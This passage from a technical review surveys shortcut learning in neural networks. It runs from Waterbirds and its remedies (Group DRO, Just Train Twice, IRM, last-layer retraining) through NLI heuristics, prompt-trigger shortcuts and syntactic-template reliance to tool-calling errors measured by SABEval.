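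The cue-conflict result suggests that a conventionally trained network usually follows texture over outline when the two conflict and the texture covers the whole picture. The suppression result suggests that such a network can recognise most ordinary objects with much of their fine texture removed, but not with their parts scrambled. Neither result shows that convolutional networks have a fixed preference. Modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was disrupted. ResNet-50 relied more on texture when Burgert and colleagues trained it on aerial and satellite images, and more on colour when they trained it on medical images.

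### Waterbirds under ordinary training

To compare remedies, researchers need a dataset in which they control the spurious correlation. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, and in the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water.

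Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on each group:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

The average accuracy is 97.3% when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. The test set breaks the correlation in half of its images, so an unweighted average over all test images would be about 86%. The worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. Other studies report worst-group accuracies from 60.0% to 74.9% for the same architecture and ordinary training, because the result depends strongly on settings such as training length. A remedy's gain therefore means little unless it is measured against a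 baseline from the same study.

### Group DRO: minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, in which rare groups count for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average with a maximum. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a network with parameters θ, the objective is

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ).

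The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it takes an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the network with the example's gradient multiplied by q_g. With η = 0.1, if one group's loss is higher than another's by 1, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.11 each time both have been updated, and by a factor of about 7.4 over 20 such rounds.

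With standard settings, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 60.0% to 76.9%. It did not help on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender. Large networks can memorise the exceptions, so the training loss falls almost to zero in every group and the highest group loss is as low as the average. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong, which stopped the network from fitting every training image. Ordinary training then did poorly on the rare group in Waterbirds, with an accuracy of only 21.3%, while Group DRO reached 84.6%.

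Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. To correct for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of training images. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%. In a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Sampling all four groups equally often, without taking the maximum over group losses, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, so most of the gain on Waterbirds comes from balancing the groups.

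Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but it can still help when the labels are somewhat wrong. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in the group labels with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% after ordinary training.

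### Just Train Twice: finding the exceptions by their errors

Since networks tend to learn the shortcut early, the training images that a partly trained network gets wrong are a rough guide to the exceptions. Just Train Twice uses them in place of group labels. It first trains a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs, or passes through the data, and collects the misclassified training images in an error set E. It then trains a second network on the objective

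λ × (sum of the losses on E) + (sum of the losses on all other images),

where λ is greater than 1. In practice, each image in E appears λ times in every epoch.

On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. The reported rates imply that about half of the set was waterbirds on water, which do not break the correlation. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class. These images still helped, since removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group gave 86.0%, close to the original result. The method thus seems to work by correcting the proportions of the groups rather than by finding particularly instructive images.

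Just Train Twice still needs group labels for the validation set. Choosing its settings by average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.5%, lower than an ordinary network tuned for worst-group accuracy. The labelled set can be small. The method scored 86.9% with 119 validation images, but 76.0% with half as many.

### Invariant risk minimisation: using differences between environments

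*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with data from several environments, such as countries or hospitals. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the correlation between cows and grass varies, while cows look the same in both. Researchers usually shuffle such data together, which discards the evidence that grass is a less stable cue than the cow's appearance.

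The aim is to find features for which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Finding them exactly would require solving one optimisation problem inside another, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. For a network f with loss L_e in environment e, it minimises

sum over e of: L_e(f) + λ × (slope of L_e(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

The number w multiplies the network's output. A slope of zero means that making all the outputs slightly more or less confident would not improve the loss in that environment.

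Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had a label that matched its class (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) in 75% of cases. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The best output for a rule based on colour is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first training environment, which corresponds to a confidence of 80%, and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single output is best in both, so the colour rule incurs a penalty. The best output for a rule based on the digit is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both environments, so it incurs no penalty. If the training environments were the same size, the colour rule would be right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while the digit rule would be right for 75% of both.

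The method can be used without knowing which feature is spurious, but each example needs an environment label, and the spurious feature's correlation with the target must differ between environments. Two random halves of one dataset won't work because they have the same correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models that invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments extends to all environments. They found no corresponding proof for nonlinear networks.

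The Waterbirds training set has no natural environments because a single recipe with one correlation strength produced all of it. *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of many methods, tested invariant risk minimisation on Waterbirds with known background labels. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. The result for ordinary training varied by 4.7 points between runs, so the difference is weak evidence of a benefit.

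### Last-layer retraining: changing the weights of learned features

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether an ordinarily trained network had failed to learn the core feature or had learned it but used it too little. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested it on full pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

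| Training images | Full pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background was removed, even the network that had seen no exceptions recognised the birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. The researchers also found that the network's score for a full picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. In a picture of a waterbird in a forest, the background's contribution can therefore outweigh the bird's, even when the bird's is correct. Similarly, a language model may detect that a tool is irrelevant but still call it because the parameter fit outweighs that evidence.

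The bottom row shows that low worst-group accuracy alone does not establish that a network uses a shortcut. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the background shortcut, yet it scored 75.2% on full pictures, about the same as the network trained on the 95% data. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently cause about as many errors as a shortcut. The evidence for a shortcut in the network trained on the 95% data is the change between the two columns, together with the effect of retraining.

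Because a network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on images in which all four groups were equally common. This balanced set contained every validation image from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. They repeated the training on ten random balanced sets, using a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and averaged the resulting weights.

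Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method needs group labels for the validation images but not for the main training set. Because it adds no new features, the earlier layers must already have contained the information about the birds.

The network had first trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds before it saw Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked well if the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less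 well if it was a car or truck. The network had apparently not learned enough about the vehicles for any new last layer to help.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks can discard important information before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. So when last-layer retraining fails, the network may still have extracted the core feature in an earlier layer.

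Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on ImageNet pictures with their original textures removed raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far less than the 81.4% reached by training the whole network on those pictures. The preference for texture therefore comes partly from how the last layer weights existing features, but the earlier layers also matter.

### Comparing the four methods

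The original studies used different baselines and settings, but *Change is Hard* ran the methods side by side. All numbers below are worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | Group knowledge for training | Group knowledge for validation | Original study, before and after | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | none required | – | 69.1% |
| Group DRO | label for every image | labels for tuning | 63.7% → 91.4% | 78.6% |
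| Just Train Twice | none | labels for tuning | 72.6% → 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | environment of every image | environments for tuning | not tested | 74.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | none | labels for tuning and for the new layer | 74.9% → 92.9% | 91.0% |

Only last-layer retraining came close to its original result. Group DRO and Just Train Twice depend on early stopping or strong penalties, which were carefully tuned in the original studies. Someone who applies these methods to a new problem may not find settings as good. Last-layer retraining has only one setting to tune, the strength of its penalty.

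### A method without group labels

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use no group labels, even for validation. Their method selects a small part of the training data in four steps:

1. Train a deliberately biased network. After each epoch, every image receives the weight e^(−loss/median loss), so the images that the network already finds easy count most.
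2. Freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs. Where the shortcut gives the right answer, the loss is already low and the second network has little to learn. Where it gives the wrong answer, the second network has to find other evidence.
3. Give each image two difficulty scores, its average loss in the biased network and its average loss in the second network.
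4. Select the images that are hard for the biased network, which are probably the exceptions. Fill the remaining places with other images from across the range of the second score.

Ordinary training on the selected tenth of Waterbirds, about 480 images, gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for training on the full dataset with both types of bird weighted equally. A random tenth gave 62.2%, so the choice of images mattered more than the size of the set. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The worst-group accuracy of 91.9% is close to the 92.1% that Fazla and Hashemi list for last-layer retraining, which uses group labels. On coloured digits with a correlation of 99.5%, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 83.4%.

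The method relies on the first network learning the spurious feature. In theory, this happens when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of images that fit the correlation. With α = 0.95, the spurious feature must be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. If the core feature is easier to learn, the first network will be biased towards the right rule, and its errors will not reliably identify the images that break the correlation.

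### Vision-language models

The models in these experiments learn one classification task from one dataset. Vision-language models learn from enormous collections of pictures and text, and they answer open-ended questions about a picture. Nobody can list all the correlations in such data, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from errors and worked back to the correlations behind them.

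Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then classified 1,717 of these errors as the result of a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In a typical case, a model answers that the weather is rainy because the picture contains an umbrella, even though the sun is shining. For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points.

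On the 124 original questions, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The original questions exaggerate the weakness because the researchers chose them from one model's errors. The generated pictures with the misleading feature are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on them, scoring 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

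The 124 cases are only 0.2% of the questions the search started with. They show that large and varied training data do not remove shortcuts, but they can't be used to estimate how often shortcuts cause errors in practice. All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the systems of late 2026.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 25.0%. Asking it to first describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them raised it to 41.9%.

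Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model with public weights, on generated pictures for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on the original questions, although each test set held only about 25 of them, and fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. After training on a mixture of misleading and ordinary pictures, the model scored 64.8% on the original questions and 74.5% on the ordinary ones.

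Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene, and that it loses accuracy elsewhere because shortcuts had contributed to its performance. The same results could also occur if the model learned to avoid whichever answer the most conspicuous feature suggests, since that answer is regularly wrong in the misleading pictures. This rule would itself be a shortcut, and it would fail on ordinary questions, where the conspicuous answer is usually right. The generated pictures without the misleading feature could help to separate the two explanations. A model that uses the whole scene should still answer questions about them correctly, whereas a model that avoids the conspicuous answer should do worse on them than before the extra training.

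## Word overlap and sentence patterns in language models

Much of the research on shortcuts in text uses natural language inference (NLI), the task in the MNLI dataset. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the hypothesis "entailment" if it must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. The intended rule is to compare the meanings of the two sentences.

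### Clues in the hypothesis alone

The two standard training sets are SNLI, whose premises include many photo captions, and MNLI, which covers ten genres of English. To build them, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used little more than single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of an MNLI test set. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%.

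The clues probably came from the workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is doing what it describes, so "nobody", "no" and "never" indicate contradiction. Adding a purpose or cause makes a neutral sentence, and replacing "dog" with "animal" makes an entailed one. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. Some may come from the instructions, which used "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed hypothesis. "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

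*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses still contain artifacts when language models write them instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full NLI models relied on these clues by splitting the test sets into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The difference suggests that the model used the clues, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. The model must also have used other evidence, because it would have scored zero on the hard part if it had always given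 the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier.

Deleting the easy examples from the training data does not reliably fix the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue to those labels instead.

### Three overlap heuristics and the HANS test

Labels also correlate with word overlap between the premise and hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. If the labels were equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses would be entailments.

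In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models had turned this correlation into a rule. They defined three heuristics, each a special case of the one before. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete grammatical unit within it. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs.

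They trained BERT on MNLI, where it reached 84% accuracy, and then tested it on HANS:

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | MNLI examples for and against the heuristic | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
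| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. In MNLI, 89% to 95% of the relevant training examples support each heuristic, which helps explain the result. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against the heuristics. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to lexical overlap, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation.

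BERT scored 0% on sentence pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Earlier work had shown that the same version of BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects. BERT therefore probably encoded this distinction but did not use it for inference, much as the Waterbirds networks recognised birds but gave too much weight to the background.

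People also make mistakes on HANS, but their errors do not follow the heuristics. Crowd workers were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MNLI, about 8% of its original size. After training on this larger set, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy changed from 84.1% to 84.4%. Since the added examples came from the same templates as the test, BERT might have just learned the templates. To check this, the researchers repeated the training several times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing the model on those six.

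Some of the learning transferred. Accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100% even when they were left out of training. In other cases BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut. Normally its accuracy was 100% on entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". That accuracy fell to 0% when the extra data contained only passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses. On an outside set of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", where the hypothesis reverses the order, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

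More pretraining also seems to weaken the heuristics. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT scored 52.4% overall on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 74.5%. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a version of product-of-experts training, which, like Fazla and Hashemi's method, combines the main model with a biased one. Their biased model was small and received only known surface features. This training raised BERT's score to 65.0% and RoBERTa's to 78.6%.

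### Shortcuts learned from a prompt

A large language model can perform a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. Tang, Kong and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, 2023) asked whether models also pick up shortcuts from those examples.

Their prompts contained four solved examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one of the labels. They then put the same trigger in test reviews that should receive the other label. The table shows the effect of the trigger sentence on four sizes of OPT, a family of open models:

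| Model | Film reviews, before and after | Product reviews, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% → 68.3% | 90.1% → 40.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% → 58.8% | 89.3% → 30.7% |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% → 69.9% | 89.0% → 39.8% |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% → 62.3% | 92.3% → 57.7% |

The trigger did little harm when it appeared only in the prompt or only in the test reviews, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the link between trigger and label. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in just one lowered accuracy.

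Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The largest OPT model did have the largest performance drop in its family on three of four datasets when the trigger was a single word, but it had the smallest drop on product reviews when the trigger was a sentence. They also tested two GPT-2 models. The smaller one barely beat guessing even without a trigger, so its small drop on film reviews isn't evidence of robustness.

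The trigger fits the labels perfectly in these prompts, as location did in the star-and-moon images, so the four examples can't show that the label depends on sentiment instead of the trigger. Only the model's existing knowledge of words such as "positive" favours the intended rule.

### Large models on the overlap tests

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on examples from MNLI and HANS and on altered MNLI examples. One alteration added a statement that is always true, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. The table gives accuracy for three of the models, with HANS limited to pairs where the heuristic is wrong. "Steps" means the prompt asked the model to reason step by step.

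| Model | MNLI | HANS: lexical overlap | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent | MNLI with added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4, steps | 81.3% | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 53.1% |
| Gemini-Pro, steps | 72.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 54.6% |
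| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, steps | 56.3% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 41.7% | 49.2% |

GPT-4 did not make BERT's lexical overlap error. It still failed about a quarter of the subsequence pairs, and it failed more when it reasoned step by step. Some sentences in these pairs also mislead human readers, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the grammar rather than ignoring it.

LLaMA2-Chat-13B's scores are harder to interpret. It scored between 95.9% and 99.7% on the HANS pairs where entailment was correct, and it answered "entailment" almost every time on two of the three sets. It also favoured that label on ordinary MNLI pairs. All HANS pairs have high overlap, so the test can't distinguish a model that follows overlap from one that prefers "entailment" regardless of the sentences. BERT's 84% on MNLI rules out such a strong preference for "entailment", but LLaMA2-Chat-13B's 54.3% is much weaker evidence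 against one. Solved examples in the prompt sometimes increased the tendency to answer "entailment". With three examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 fell from 53.8% to 3.1% on the difficult subsequence pairs.

GPT-4 lost 31 points when the negation was added, and its answers shifted towards "contradiction", as expected if it used a negation shortcut. Odd text alone also lowered its score, by 18 points when Yuan and colleagues added a phrase without a negation, such as "red is red", five times.

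GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 date from 2023. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) used counterfactual pairs to test a different correlation in a more recent open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which the patient's gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Changing one gender word altered the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, with the highest rate for hypertension. Some of these changes may reflect general instability, because a model that is nearly undecided can switch its answer after any small edit. Llama 3.1 8B is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

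### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Word overlap concerns which words appear, but Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a correlation between grammatical form and subject area that can remain even when all the words change. If questions about geography usually have one grammatical form in the training data and questions about films another, a model could use the form to work out what kind of answer to give. The researchers call a subject area a "domain" and a sequence of parts of speech a "syntactic template" (for example, adverb, verb, proper noun, verb).

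To separate structure from meaning, they prepared five versions of each prompt. For "Where is Paris located?" these are:

- exact: the original wording;
- synonym: "Whereabouts is Paris situated?", with the same structure and meaning;
- antonym: "Where is Paris undefined?", with the same structure but a different meaning;
- disfluent: "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", with the same structure but no meaning;
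- paraphrase: "Can you tell me where to find Paris?", with the same meaning but a different structure.

A model that understands the question should do well on the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. A model that relies on structure should also give the usual answer, "France", to the antonym version, and should do worse when a prompt about one domain has the structure of another.

For a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia, each linking a subject such as Paris to an answer such as France. They gave every type of fact its own template. Facts about countries, for instance, followed the pattern "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The wording was deliberately vague, so that no word would reveal the domain. They trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on about 21,600 such sentences. In the cross-domain test,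 they put the same subjects and answers into another domain's template. The largest of the instruction-tuned models, with 13 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Version of the prompt | Template from the same domain | Template from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym | 93% | 56% |
| Disfluent | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy on the exact versions fell 54 points when the pairing of structure and domain was broken. The drop was 51 points for the model with 1 billion parameters and 41 for the model with 7 billion, so greater size did not prevent it. If the models had only memorised that Paris goes with France, changing the template would not have mattered. The equal scores for synonyms and antonyms show that the key words had little influence within the familiar domain. But structure alone was not enough, because accuracy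 on the disfluent versions was low.

The experiment's design may exaggerate how readily a model relies on sentence structure. Paris is linked to a country, a continent and other things, and because the wording was vague, the template was the main clue to which one the sentence required. Relying on the template was therefore a sensible way to fit these training data. The experiment shows that a model can associate grammatical form with a domain, but ordinary questions usually contain words that specify the information wanted.

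Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They took templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions, and tried each input with every template. They counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered it correctly in the exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. On tweets labelled by sentiment, accuracy on the synonym versions was 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, 69% and 36% for GPT-4o, and 33% in both cases for Llama-4-Maverick. They also report that unfamiliar sentence structures can change whether a model refuses a request.

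This part of the evidence is weaker. The researchers defined the cross-domain prompts by the model's failures on the exact wording, so near-copies of those prompts would probably fail more often whatever the cause. OLMo-2-7B also scored only 46% on the in-domain antonym versions, where reliance on structure should have produced a high score. GPT-4o-mini's scores on this task are all multiples of an eighth or a ninth, which suggests each score averages very few items. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because outsiders don't know whether those models were trained on FlanV2. The researchers also did not test reasoning models.

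### Ways of finding shortcuts in text

The hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline, a model that receives too little of the input to solve the task properly. If it does well, the part it receives must contain clues that predict the labels. The method takes little compute and does not require researchers to guess the clues in advance. But it tests the dataset, and a model with the full input may not use the same clues. Srikanth and Rudinger made this point in the title of a 2022 paper, "Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't". A partial-input baseline also misses any shortcut that depends on a relation between the two parts of the input. For example, a hypothesis-only classifier cannot measure word overlap because it does not receive the premise.

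Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, test the model itself. Someone who knows the task makes small changes to a test example, usually to change the right answer. For example, in two sentence pairs from McCoy and colleagues, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both pairs have the same word overlap, so a model that relies on word overlap will get one right and the other wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, but it never gets both right.

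A contrast set can expose a shortcut only if its edits change the correct label while leaving the shortcut's cue in place. If the editor turns an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not", a model that associates "not" with contradiction will answer both versions correctly. The edits are also limited to changes the editor thinks of, and a failure does not by itself show which feature the model used.

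Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, automates the search for possible features. A language model is given training examples without their labels and generates surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for an example. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns whose association with a label appears in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to ten. The counterfactual edits then test whether a classifier uses the remaining patterns. Removing overlap of more than two words lowered the probability BERT assigned to "entailment" by 15.0 percentage points on average, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability it assigned to "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

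The tests also gave a sensible result where the patterns were part of the task. On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found words that strongly predict the label, such as "stupid" and "superb". Rewriting the reviews to remove those words but keep the sentiment did not significantly change BERT's predictions for any of the 13 patterns UNMASK could test.

A pattern that fails the test may still affect a model's predictions. The MNLI pattern most strongly associated with its label pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed for both BERT and RoBERTa, though its average measured effect was 7.4 points, close to that of negation. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect reliably. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a short program, such as topic or writing style. In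 a check of 100 of its accepted edits, 6 did not preserve the correct label.

### From matching words to matching parameters

In both overlap heuristics and attribute-matching errors, the model infers a relation that does not hold because parts of one text match parts of another. In HANS, every word of "The doctor paid the actor" has a counterpart in the premise, but in the premise, the actor paid the doctor. In the PlayStation example, the title and the region in the request both match parameters of the Nintendo Switch tool. The correct answer depends on the roles of the two people in the first case and the function of the tool in the second, which the matches do not capture.

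The tool case requires a more abstract match. The word "Canadian" does not have to appear in the tool definition, and the model has to recognise it as a possible value for the region. A count of shared words could therefore miss the match. A partial-input baseline would also miss it, because the match depends on both the request and the tool definition.

A contrast set could still expose the error. In one pair, the request and parameters would stay the same while the tool's name and description changed from Nintendo Switch to PlayStation. The right action would change from declining to calling, but a model that calls any tool whose parameters fit would call it both times. Such pairs might also help in training if both versions are included. If the added examples contained only irrelevant tools with fitting parameters, a model could learn to decline whenever the parameters fit, as BERT learned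 to reject entailed passives.

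## Calling an irrelevant tool because its parameters fit the request

If a model responds to the PlayStation question by calling the Nintendo Switch tool, both parameters get sensible values and the program runs normally. The result describes the wrong shop, but the user sees no error message. Liu and colleagues also mention a more serious case, where the user wants a refund and the model only has a tool for transferring funds.

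### Relevance and fit as separate conditions

A test case consists of a tool t and a request q. The tool has a function f_t and the user has a goal g_q. The tool is irrelevant if f_t does not help achieve g_q.

Let P_t = {p₁, …, p_n} be the tool's parameters and A_q = {a₁, …, a_m} the query attributes. Structural alignment holds if there is a bijection between the two sets in which every attribute is a valid value for its parameter. A bijection pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of the other and leaves nothing over, so n must equal m. Liu and colleagues write this as an indicator:

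b(t, q) = 1 if such a bijection exists, and 0 if not.

In the PlayStation example, b = 1 even though the Switch tool has no parameter for "PlayStation", because the definition treats that word as part of the goal and not as an attribute. If the tool had a "platform" parameter, "PlayStation" would become an attribute. Structural alignment therefore depends partly on how someone divides the request into a goal and its details.

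Structural alignment bias is the systematic tendency to call a tool because its parameters fit the request (b = 1), regardless of whether the tool serves the goal. To measure it, researchers need cases where the parameters fit but the tool is irrelevant.

### How SABEval creates such cases

Liu and colleagues built a dataset of these cases, SABEval, from tools in two existing test collections. They dropped tools with nested parameters and made all the remaining parameters required. Then they turned each tool into a template by replacing its specific subject with a placeholder. In one template, the tool finds an athlete's profile from their full name, and the placeholder is the sport. Filling it with basketball, cricket or any of ten other sports produces sibling tools, which have identical parameters but mutually exclusive functions.

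GPT-4o wrote five requests for each sibling. Every request had to name the sport (or its equivalent in other templates) and supply a value for every parameter. The researchers then paired each request with a different sibling, so that a request for a cricketer's profile might come with the basketball tool. No case includes the right tool, so any call is an error. The dataset has 5,050 cases, drawn from 101 templates with 10 pairs of siblings each and 5 requests per pair.

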